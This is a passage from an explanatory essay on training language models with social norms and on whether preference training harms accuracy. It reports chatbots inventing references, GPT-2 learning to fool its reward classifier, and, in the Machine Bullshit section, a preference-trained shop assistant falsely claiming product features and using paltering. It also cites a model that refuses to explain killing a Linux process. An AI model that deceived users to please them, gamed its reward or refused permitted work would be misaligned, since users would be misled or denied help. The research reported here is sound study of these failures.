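Jennifer Lackey rejects both rules in *Norms of Assertion* (2007). She holds that a speaker should assert something only if it is reasonable for the speaker to believe it, and partly because it is reasonable. In her best-known example, a teacher who believes in creationism teaches her class evolution because she recognises that the evidence supports it. On most accounts, the teacher doesn't know that what she teaches is true, because she doesn't believe it, but Lackey thinks her assertion is entirely proper.

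The table applies the three norms to a chatbot that tells our user, without hedging, "This paper supports your sentence". It does not address whether chatbots really assert anything.

| How the chatbot got the reference | Truth | Knowledge | Reasonable belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed, and no such paper exists | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Guessed, and the paper happens to exist and fit | Kept | Broken | Broken |
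| Found it in a reliable catalogue, whose entry is wrong | Broken | Broken | Kept |
| Found the paper and read it correctly | Kept | Kept | Kept |

A checker needs only the answer to apply the truth norm, but to apply the other two norms it also needs information about how the chatbot got the answer. A program that rewards every real reference therefore also rewards lucky guesses.

Penalties for wrong answers partly fix this, because they discourage unlikely guesses and so can teach a model to take account of its evidence. This comes close to Lackey's norm but not to Williamson's. Even a confidence threshold of 99.9 percent would allow the remark about the ticket if the lottery had 10,000 tickets and one winner.

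Lackey's norm seems the most practical for training. It doesn't require the speaker to believe the statement, which helps because philosophers disagree about whether chatbots believe anything. Someone would still have to define what it is reasonable for a chatbot to believe. A model that followed this norm would sometimes be wrong, but only when good evidence was misleading. The other two norms forbid all false assertions, and no training can guarantee that a model will make none, because even careful checking sometimes fails.

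None of the three norms requires the chatbot to say anything, so a model that answered every request with "I don't know" would follow all of them as long as it really didn't know. Such a model would be useless, but the role of a librarian adds a duty to look for an answer.

### Polite falsehoods

Politeness depends much more on how the listener feels than on the facts. A guest who praises a dry cake follows the norm by saying something false. By the same norm, supplying a reference is more polite than disappointing a user who expects one.

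Other norms of presentation can outweigh truth. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji in which answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

The timing of sanctions makes this worse. Users are annoyed as soon as a chatbot bluntly contradicts them, and its developer may see their complaints. When the chatbot invents a reference, the annoyance comes weeks later, from an examiner who may never have used the chatbot. If developers train on reactions within conversations, the training data will contain many sanctions for bluntness and very few for falsehood.

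Norms of scholarship and testimony are different because meeting them depends on facts outside the conversation. A footnote is acceptable only if the cited work exists and supports the claim, and a witness must have seen what she reports. A model can learn from text alone to sound like a scholar or a witness, but someone has to check those facts to find out whether it has met the norm.

Sanctions alone may not teach a model the right norm. Suppose readers object to every clumsy invented citation and miss every convincing one. Their reactions fit the rules "cite only works that exist" and "don't cite works that look fake" equally well. The two rules differ only for convincing inventions, which are the cases that matter most. A human scholar can tell which rule her colleagues mean because they have told her and she understands its purpose. A model trained only on the reactions would have no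 reason to pick the right one. Training on norms therefore improves accuracy only if it includes the rule itself or checks that can distinguish the two rules.

### Conflicting, unjust and changing norms

Norms can conflict. Many developers aim for chatbots that are helpful, harmless and honest, and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that these aims are often in tension. A chatbot trained to avoid harm may refuse to explain how to kill a Linux process, even though that only means stopping a program. They also object that the three aims are vaguely defined. In one influential paper, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

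Supporters of role-specific norms can reply that a role often settles which norms take priority. A librarian helps by finding real works, so an invented title doesn't count as help. But this works less well for a general chatbot, which may be a librarian in one message and a novelist's assistant in the next. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that many conversations mix purposes, as satire does. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues prefer smaller models with limited purposes, whose requirements developers can state and test.

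Customising chatbots for communities also has a drawback. Leibo and colleagues point out that communities differ in their epistemic norms, which govern what kinds of argument people accept. A group that distrusts medical journals could have a chatbot that cited only the group's own pamphlets, and the group would find its answers appropriate. One compromise would be to let communities choose the tone and subject matter but require every system to cite only real works and describe them accurately. The chatbot could still cite the pamphlets, but users would know where its claims came from.

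Leibo and colleagues admit that some norms are unjust. People once considered slavery appropriate, and in offices today women do more than their share of unrewarding tasks because colleagues expect it of them. A model that learned such norms accurately would help preserve them. Pooling more labels doesn't solve the problem if most raters fail to notice a form of discrimination. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add that even when raters come from many countries, they may give the answers they think their mostly American or Western employers want.

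Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the people whom a system affects should negotiate its norms. They call this approach contractualist, after the tradition in moral philosophy that justifies rules by whether people could reasonably agree to them. Where people can't agree, developers could use the norms those people would agree to if they negotiated. Groups could also run separate systems where these place little burden on others. It should also be easier to agree on a few rules than on how to weigh everyone's preferences.

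The last point is persuasive for references, since hardly anyone would defend a right to made-up ones. Hypothetical agreement is more worrying because somebody has to work out what people would have agreed to, and in practice that is likely to be the developer.

Norms also change, so a model that learned them once may hold people back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with a mathematical model in which every user has a personal assistant. The assistant keeps a running estimate of the user's values, and its influence pulls the user towards that estimate. Meanwhile, changing circumstances alter which values would serve the user best, and the user gradually learns from experience. If we ignore random variation and other people's influence, their equations give a steady gap between the best values, $E$, and the user's actual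 values, $V$:

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $v$ is how quickly the best values change, $w$ is how quickly the user learns from experience, $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, and $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. Without an assistant, $\alpha$ is zero and the gap is $v/w$. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, the gap is five times $v/w$. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.2 reduces the gap to twice $v/w$.

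These numbers are only illustrations, and the model assumes that assistants pull users towards their old values, but it shows why a developer can't treat norms as something to learn once. The problem is smaller for references. Scholars may change their minds about which kinds of source are respectable, but that won't make a nonexistent paper real.

### Institutions and a legal duty to tell the truth

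A norm of honesty has little effect if nobody notices when it is broken. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that replacing raters with a reward model gives people fewer chances to catch false answers.

They also argue that a language model can't honestly say how sure it is, because it has no access to its own workings. Results from Wei and colleagues and from Kang and colleagues suggest that this is too pessimistic. Both groups trained models to abstain, and the models' "I don't know" was informative, whether or not it came from introspection.

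They argue more broadly that no tuning method alone can make a system safe, because safety also depends on who runs the system, how people use it and who can object when it fails. They want developers to design institutions and procedures along with the model, and to judge the model's effects as well as its outputs. They mention a training method in which evaluators see the later consequences of an interaction before rating it. An evaluator who had watched a student fail a course over a fake reference would probably rate the original answer differently.

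Scholarship already relies on institutions of this kind, such as libraries, journals and examination boards. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell propose adding the law to these. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), they use the term "careless speech" for answers that sound helpful and confident but contain errors, misleading references or biased information. They fear that such errors, though each may be minor, will together gradually degrade what a society knows.

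They examine European law and find only limited duties to tell the truth, which apply in particular sectors. They propose a wider duty on the companies that provide language models, drawing on the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries. They also cite a German case in which a court held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Because the duty falls on the company, it applies whether or not the chatbot can assert anything or feel ashamed.

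One worry is that courts or governments would decide what is true. Wachter and her co-authors want open, democratic processes to decide this instead, but these may be slow and won't end disagreement about contested subjects. The duty would be easier to defend if it required a company to check its model's answers carefully, instead of making every false sentence unlawful. It would then be closer to Lackey's norm than to the truth norm.

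References would be a good place for a regulator to start, because it could test a sample instead of trying to catch every breach. If it looked up 1,000 randomly chosen references and all of them existed, it could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than three in a thousand of all references were invented. Checking whether the same 1,000 works supported the claims they were cited for would take one careful reader nearly seven weeks, at thirty references a day.

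## How models have been trained on social norms

Researchers began training language models on social norms before most of the arguments for doing so appeared. They trained early systems to judge behaviour described in a text, such as a theft in a story, and later ones to follow rules about their own output. The difference matters for references because a model that fakes a footnote, often in a sentence that looks innocent, is breaking a norm itself rather than describing someone else breaking it.

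### A classifier as the reward

In the American children's comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*, which teaches good behaviour, Goofus always does the wrong thing and Gallant always does the right one, so each example of behaviour is already labelled right or wrong. In 2019, Spencer Frazier and others used the strip to train a classifier, a program that sorts sentences by whether they describe acceptable behaviour. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, used classifiers of this kind to tune GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3.

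They took the smallest version of GPT-2 and trained separate copies on everyday five-sentence stories, plot ideas from a handbook for writers, and summaries of science-fiction plots. Each copy then received sentences from its own kind of story and wrote the next sentence. The classifier gave that sentence a value $C$, which was 1 if the behaviour was acceptable and 0 if it was not. Put together, the paper's equations make the loss for a sentence

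$$L = \ell\,\big[1 + \rho\,\beta\,(1 - C)\big]$$

$\ell$ is the ordinary word-prediction loss averaged over the sentence, $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\beta$ shrinks a little with each round of training. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the RLHF formula.) An acceptable sentence incurs only the ordinary loss, which helps keep the text fluent, while an unacceptable one incurs a larger loss. Unlike a preference label, the classifier's label doesn't depend on a comparison, so two bad sentences would both be penalised.

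At least three crowdworkers labelled each generated sentence. The classifiers' labels matched the majority's on 81 percent of sentences for the plot handbook, 82 percent for science fiction and 91 percent for everyday stories. The table shows how often GPT-2 described unacceptable behaviour before and after the norm training.

| Stories | According to the classifier | According to people | Relative fall, according to people |
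|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 64% to 26% | 58% to 23% | 61% |
| Plot handbook | 81% to 59% | 73% to 53% | 27% |
| Science fiction | 35% to 16% | 27% to 18% | 31% |

The largest test by far was on science fiction, where the classifier's figures imply a fall of 55 percent but the crowdworkers' figures imply only 31 percent. The training rewarded whatever the classifier accepted, so GPT-2 may partly have learned to write sentences that the classifier misjudged. Reward models fitted to preferences have the same weakness.

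Peng and colleagues also compared norm labels with sentiment labels, because developers sometimes use a cheerful tone as a stand-in for good behaviour. The two matched on only 53 percent of sentences. A character can do something cruel in a happy scene, for example.

The experiment did not measure factual accuracy, and its fictional stories contained few facts to check. The classifier judged each sentence without its context, by the mainstream American standards of the comic strip, and could not have recognised an invented reference. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they were early evidence that a learned judgement about norms could serve as a reward. Later researchers collected far more judgements.

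### Collected judgements and Delphi

Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that Maxwell Forbes and others released in 2020, contains about 292,000 rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about everyday situations. One is that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Many of the situations come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

The Allen Institute for AI used Social Chemistry to build Delphi, a system that gives moral verdicts on situations described in a few words. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi and its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines several existing datasets and holds 1.7 million judgements. About 1.5 million of these come from Social Chemistry, rewritten as questions and answers. Delphi is an 11-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with supervised learning to predict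 the crowdworkers' verdicts. Its verdicts are that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong.

Delphi's measured accuracy depends on how its verdicts are grouped. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that it matched 80.4 percent of held-out judgements when the possible verdicts were good, discretionary and bad, and 94.5 percent when "good" and "discretionary" counted as one. If both figures come from the same answers, about seven in ten of its mistakes in the three-verdict version confused something good with something merely permitted.

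*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) later reported an accuracy of 92.8 percent for Delphi, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3 and 79.5 percent for GPT-4. The researchers conclude that general alignment training does not fully teach a model to predict human moral judgements. But Delphi had an advantage because its training and test judgements came from the same datasets. GPT-3 rose to 82.8 percent when the prompt included some examples, which suggests that much of its deficit came from lacking examples of how the crowdworkers labelled things. The comparison also stops at GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

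All these figures measure agreement with crowdworkers. Delphi classifies helping a friend spread fake news as bad, which is sensible, but it has no way to check whether a particular story is fake. It would probably classify inventing a source as bad too, but it couldn't identify an invented one.

#### Public failures and criticism

The public could try Delphi online from October 2021, and embarrassing answers soon spread on social media. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. It also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but called $15 billion wasteful. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon after, visitors had to accept terms and conditions before asking questions.

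Delphi's developers themselves reported that it struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because of being in a hurry, according to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. People would rarely accept that excuse, but many would accept an emergency. A model that has learned that a good reason can justify an act still needs to learn which reasons are good enough.

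Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole project and call such models "unsafe at any accuracy". They argue that ethics develops through debate and dissent, so an average of people's current opinions can't replace it. At best, Delphi reproduces the views that the people who supplied its data held when they supplied it. Its developers called it descriptive, meaning it reports what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that telling someone "it's wrong" is prescriptive. And if that answer does harm, nobody can hold the model responsible.

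They also found that the data mixed different kinds of judgement. Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not immoral. It outputs "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee, both by Mormons, whose religion has forbidden it, and by pregnant women, who may have a medical reason to avoid it. Like preference labels, these verdicts don't include the reasons for them.

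Jiang and colleagues now accept that Delphi absorbed the prejudices of its crowdworkers, who were mostly educated, white and American. They still defend learning from examples, because abstract rules often conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and because a researcher who picks the rules can more easily impose their own values. But they no longer think examples are enough, and say future systems should combine crowdsourced judgements with top-down constraints. They follow the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed finding moral patterns in people's judgements about cases, and later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgements.

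Such constraints could remove some of the bias. But they don't settle who should choose the principles, and they leave Delphi's answers as prescriptive as before, so Talat and colleagues' more basic objection still applies.

### Eighty written answers

A developer can also show a model how to behave with a few carefully written examples. Solaiman and Dennison tried this on GPT-3 at OpenAI in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021). They chose eight sensitive subjects, including health, injustice and terrorism, and wrote down a position on each, drawing on American law and international human rights law. Their position on health, for instance, was that the model should not diagnose illnesses or present unconventional medicine as a scientific alternative to treatment.

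A professional writer then answered 80 questions. Seventy covered broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten covered subjects on which the model had done badly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these questions and answers. They fine-tuned another copy on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia to check whether any well-written text would have the same effect.

Raters who didn't know which model had written an answer scored it from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the stated position. For the largest model, the average rose from 3.20 to 4.56 on health, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Toxicity scores fell more than they did in the comparison model. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had nothing similar among the 80 training questions. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the examples brought out behaviour GPT-3 had already learned from its original training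 text, which would explain how so few examples could have such a broad effect.

Sometimes the more appropriate answer was clearly the more accurate one. When asked how to treat cancer, the original GPT-3 recommended dietary changes and disparaged doctors. The tuned model advised seeing a doctor and mentioned surgery, chemotherapy and radiation.

In a less reassuring example, the tuned model was asked a hostile question about Muslims and terrorism. It rejected the stereotype, but added that "numerous studies", none of which it named, had traced the vast majority of terrorism to anger, disenfranchisement and greed instead of ideology. Solaiman and Dennison call the answer safer and more accurate than the original model's, and it surely was. But the raters were scoring how well the answer fit a position, and an answer that appeals to studies that may not exist can still fit very well.

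Writers were asked to give factually correct answers and encouraged to consult the internet. The only test of factual knowledge was Quizbowl, a set of trivia questions, on which the largest model's score rose from 72.9 to 74.3. Scores on most of the other ability tests, such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, changed by less than a percentage point.

### Written rules

Developers can also state norms directly and train the model to follow them. DeepMind did this with Sparrow, a chatbot that Amelia Glaese, Nat McAleese and others described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Sparrow's 23 rules included not making threats and not pretending to be human.

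Besides comparing answers, the raters tried in some conversations to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, then recorded whether it had. The researchers used these records to train a reward model that estimates whether an answer breaks a given rule. Sparrow's training combined this model's score with one learned from ordinary preference labels. Unlike a general preference, a label about one named rule identifies the standard the rater was applying.

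Sparrow could also search the web, and it showed raters the passage it had used to support a factual claim. The two parts of the design need separate figures:

- When people tried to make Sparrow break its rules, it did so in 8 percent of conversations.
- When people asked it factual questions, the evidence it gave supported its answer 78 percent of the time.

The first figure can't be used to judge the other 22 percent of factual answers, since an answer can be polite, safe and unsupported. The 78 percent doesn't quite measure truth either, because a web page can support a false claim. Still, Sparrow's approach suits our user's request well. A passage from a search engine has a real source, so the rater only has to read the passage and decide whether it supports the claim, which is much quicker than reading a whole paper.

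After Sparrow, a research system, companies kept the idea of written rules but relied less on people to apply them. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and others at Anthropic had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its own answers using a written principle, and revise them. They fine-tuned the model on the revisions, then replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback based on the principles, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The main results were crowdworkers' judgements of how helpful and harmless the answers were. The model judged answers from their text alone, so a principle favouring honesty could help only where the model could already recognise a falsehood.

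In January 2026, Anthropic released a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which it uses to generate and rank training answers. According to the constitution, Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and should be calibrated and open about how confident it is. Even white lies are ruled out, which makes the standard stricter than ordinary politeness, under which a guest may praise a dry cake.

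OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since. As a rule of thumb, it ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. An invented reference stated as fact is a confident wrong answer, so it ranks below "I found none".

The ranking places a wrong answer below an abstention, as Kalai and colleagues also recommend, but it doesn't set the size of the gap. A developer still has to choose the penalty, and with it the confidence threshold, before using the rule in training.

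Publishing a rule also doesn't show that the model obeys it. OpenAI had already published its ranking when Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5, yet GPT-5 answered too often even when the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer. But outsiders can test a model against a published rule, which they can't do with the unwritten standards of a few dozen raters.

### Rules from the public

When a company writes the rules, it also decides whose norms count. In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit, proposed an alternative called democratic fine-tuning. A chatbot asks people how an AI system should respond to a difficult request and what they would want it to pay attention to. It turns each person's reply into a short description of a value. Other participants then look at pairs of values and say whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. These judgements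 form a network that the institute calls a moral graph. A developer could then train a model to act on the values that participants judged wisest for each kind of situation.

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tested the interviews and the graph in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the graph was fair. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, though nobody had given their views extra weight in advance.

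This partly answers the problem with pooling labels, where seven careless raters can outvote three careful ones. If the careful minority can explain what they care about, others may recognise it as wiser. However, the study measured what people thought of the process and did not test a model trained on the results. Its method also suits questions of value better than questions of fact. Participants might well agree that a chatbot should admit when it has found no source, but their agreement wouldn't help the chatbot tell a real source from an invented one.

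### Rules that a model looks up

Training writes norms into a model's parameters, where they are hard to change. *Align on the Fly* (2023) keeps them outside the model, in a database of 957,778 rules. Nearly all are Chinese laws and regulations. The rest include 2,376 rules from company and association guidelines, 655 moral rules from school textbooks, and 1,000 explanations of everyday social norms that GPT-4 wrote from human-labelled examples. When a question arrives, software finds the rules closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt. The model needs no further training, and when a law changes, someone only has to edit the database.

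The researchers tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On questions related to China's national judicial examination, GPT-4's score rose from 57.2 to 62.3 percent. Its score rose more, from 84.4 to 94.7 percent, on legal questions that GPT-4 had written from the stored rules and people had reviewed. When the researchers supplied the exact rule behind each of these questions, GPT-4 scored 97.8 percent, so imperfect retrieval had lowered its score by about three points.

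The benefit almost disappeared for everyday social norms. GPT-4's score on 2,000 questions rose from 56.1 to 56.6 percent, a gain of nine right answers. Leibo and colleagues' distinction between explicit and implicit norms may explain this. A legal question usually has a text that settles it, but most norms of daily life have never been written down, and a thousand explanations can't cover them. Some weaker models gained much more, and one version of Llama 2 improved by almost 12 points. Others got worse on some tests. Llama 2's smallest version, for example, lost three points on the judicial questions.

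The tests measured whether a model could identify what a rule requires. For law, that is a kind of factual accuracy, since an answer about a statute can be right or wrong. But a multiple-choice test can't show whether the model would make up a statute when writing freely. The same design might help with references if the database held a library catalogue as well as rules. The model would then have the rule "cite only works that exist" and a list of works to check its citations against.

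### Norms that change

An editable database still needs someone to notice that a norm has changed. Tomašev and colleagues are interested in what happens if a personal assistant notices late. In their mathematical model, assistants pull users back towards their old values. An extension of the model adds the possibility that norms themselves depend on what people value. Suppose that outside events, such as new technology, would change norms at speed $v$, and that institutions follow the population's values at rate $k$. Norms then actually change at speed

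$$\frac{v}{1 + \dfrac{k}{w}\left(1 + \dfrac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

As before, $w$ is how quickly users learn from experience, $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, and $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate of the user's values. Let $k$ equal $w$. Without assistants, norms change at half of $v$, because people adapt slowly and institutions wait for them. With $\alpha$ at 0.2 and $\lambda$ at 0.05, norms change at a sixth of $v$. If the assistants update four times as fast, norms change at a third of $v$. The researchers call this double stagnation, since the assistants slow both the users and the society around them.

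Their proposed remedy is to weaken the assistant's pull while a user is out of step with new conditions. If the gap between the user's values and the best values stays at $d$, the pull settles at

$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 + c\,d^2}$$

where $\alpha_0$ is its normal strength and $c$ sets how sensitive it is to the gap. When $c\,d^2$ is 1, the pull falls by half. If the gap then triples, the pull falls to a tenth of normal. In simulations, this freed users from outdated values after a sudden change, and it worked better when the assistant also updated its estimate faster.

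The assistant would need to know $d$, which is difficult in practice. In a simulation the researchers decide which values are best, but a real developer can't observe them and would need a substitute, such as the user's satisfaction. An assistant that adjusted itself to keep users satisfied could easily become sycophantic. Tomašev and colleagues supported their proposal with simulations but did not train a language model, so the method is not yet tested.

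They also use the model to study constitutions, and find that local cultures become more alike when every assistant pulls its user towards the same developer-chosen values, even if users have little influence on each other. The researchers suggest that a constitution might contain different principles for different contexts. That seems sensible for norms of tone or family life, but more uniformity would do little harm for a rule against inventing references.

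### Which methods measured accuracy

Most of this work measured whether people, or a model standing in for them, found the behaviour acceptable.

| Method | Main measurements | Test of factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier as reward (Peng and colleagues) | Unacceptable behaviour in stories, fluency | None |
| Delphi | Agreement with crowdworkers | None |
| Written answers (Solaiman and Dennison) | Toxicity, fit with stated positions | Trivia questions |
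| Sparrow | Rule-breaking, raters' preferences | Whether evidence supported factual answers |
| Constitutional AI | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Not among the main results |
| Democratic fine-tuning | Participants' views of the process | None |
| *Align on the Fly* | Multiple-choice questions on law and morality | Knowledge of laws only |
| Evolving norms (Tomašev and colleagues) | Simulated values and well-being | None |

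Only Sparrow's researchers checked the factual claims a model made in its own answers. The trivia test of GPT-3 was meant to check that fine-tuning hadn't damaged the model's existing abilities. A model can keep all its knowledge of trivia and still invent a reference when asked about something it doesn't know.

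## Whether preference training makes answers less accurate

Researchers have tested accuracy much more often in preference-trained models than in norm-trained ones, but the results conflict. Preference training makes answers more accurate in some experiments, hardly changes accuracy in others, and in a few lowers it while raising people's approval. Such a drop is the hardest to notice, because a developer who looked only at approval would think the model was improving.

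### InstructGPT

The first large test had mixed results, though people often report it as a simple success. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, and it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT added other information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

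GPT-3 is the base model, though, and InstructGPT went through supervised fine-tuning before any preference training. The charts in OpenAI's public announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), show the two stages separately.

| Model | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | Answers with invented content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.224 | 41.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.206 | 7.8% |
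| After preference training (InstructGPT) | 0.413 | 17.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the inventions but did not improve the TruthfulQA score. Preference training then doubled that score but also more than doubled the inventions. The paper's figure of 21 percent for InstructGPT would make the rise in inventions larger. InstructGPT therefore provides evidence for both sides, depending on the measure and on which earlier model it is compared with. Some of the rise in inventions may come from longer answers, which have more room for additions.

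The second measure is probably more relevant to our user's request for a source, because an invented reference is an unsupported addition rather than a popular falsehood.

Part of InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA came from caution. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, and GPT-3 was worse at this. OpenAI had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this also taught the model to hedge too much. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict the result. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it mentioned unnamed experts who think a sock helps the brain recover, then said there was no hard evidence. The researchers picked these prompts to show the model's faults, so the examples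 don't show how common those faults were. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size.

Preference training also lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original next-word training, though the model still scored below GPT-3 on three of the tests. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model worked less well. This kind of loss can occur even if raters don't favour wrong answers, because a model that changes to suit one set of tasks can get worse at others.

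### Similar accuracy, worse calibration

The best-known evidence that accuracy hardly changes comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model averaged 73.7 percent before preference training and 74.0 percent after. But its calibration got much worse. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts answers into groups by the model's confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

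$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. On a set of test questions, GPT-4's error rose from 0.007 to 0.074, so the average gap between accuracy and confidence grew from less than one percentage point to about seven.

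The formula for the ideally tuned model shows how this can happen even if raters are sensible. Suppose a base model gives one answer a 70 percent chance and another 30 percent, and over many such questions these probabilities match how often each answer is right. If the model samples its answers, it is right $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58$ percent of the time. Raters with the same partial knowledge prefer the more likely answer 70 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, tuning raises that answer's probability to 84 percent, and the model is right 64 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the model almost always gives the more likely answer and is right 70 percent of the time. Tuning has raised accuracy by 12 points, but the model now assigns nearly 100 percent probability to answers that are wrong 30 percent of the time.

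*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites the GPT-4 report for the general claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. It also points out that a model can express confidence through the probabilities of its words, by stating a percentage, or by hedging and refusing, and may be well calibrated in one of these ways but not in another. In tuned models, the stated percentage is sometimes better calibrated than the probabilities. The GPT-4 figures concern probabilities that a chatbot's users never see, so they don't prove that preference training makes a model sound overconfident.

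It is also hard to say whether the effect persists, because the main before-and-after evidence for a commercial model is more than three years old. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that each gave results on dozens of tests but no calibration results. They ran no new experiments and present the check as an illustration, not a full survey.

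### A shop assistant trained to please

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, report a much larger loss of truthfulness. They use "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense, for speech produced without regard for truth, and their Bullshit Index measures how little a model's claims depend on its own estimate of the truth:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

For each statement, $p$ is the probability the model gives to its being true when asked in multiple-choice form, and $y$ is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The correlation between $p$ and $y$ is $r$. Suppose a model gives two statements a 90 percent chance of being true and two others a 10 percent chance. If it asserts only the two likely statements, the index is 0. If it asserts one likely and one unlikely statement, the index is 1. If it asserts both likely statements and one unlikely one, the index is about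 0.42. A model that asserts only the two unlikely statements also scores 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs, so a low index doesn't prove honesty.

The main test was a simulated shop. A customer chooses among three products and can see their prices, but only the assistant can see their features. The customer asks for a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. Liang and colleagues varied the assistant's data about the cheapest product. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that this product had the feature.

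| The assistant's data | Claimed the feature before preference training | Claimed it after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so before the training, the data supported about 73 percent of the assistant's claims that the product had the feature. Afterwards, the data supported only 39 percent. A customer who knew nothing would have had a 33 percent chance of being right, so the assistant's claims had become little more reliable than a guess.

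The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped reporting what its own estimates implied, more than it had become confused about the products. That conclusion relies on multiple-choice probabilities, which are only a rough measure of what a model believes.

They also counted four kinds of misleading speech. Empty rhetoric is fluent language with no content. Paltering is saying something true to mislead, as when a salesman praises a fund's past returns and omits its risks. Weasel words are vague phrases such as "many experts say", and unverified claims are assertions without evidence. Besides the shop, they used a set of political prompts and BullshitEval, their own set of 2,400 scenarios with assistants in 100 roles. All four kinds became more common on all three tests.

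| Reported increase after preference training | Shop | BullshitEval | Political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

Meanwhile, the share of shop answers with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. Paltering now lowered customers' results by 0.89, up from 0.49, on a scale from −1 (worst) to 1 (best).

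The counts come from a language model, and the categories are hard to apply consistently. People who labelled the same texts agreed with each other only slightly more than chance (0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the model's labels matched the majority's 70 to 90 percent of the time. On a disputed political question, a phrase that counts as a weasel word may also be a fair description of the disagreement. The test of product features is stronger evidence, because the product data shows whether a claim was justified.

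#### How close this is to commercial training

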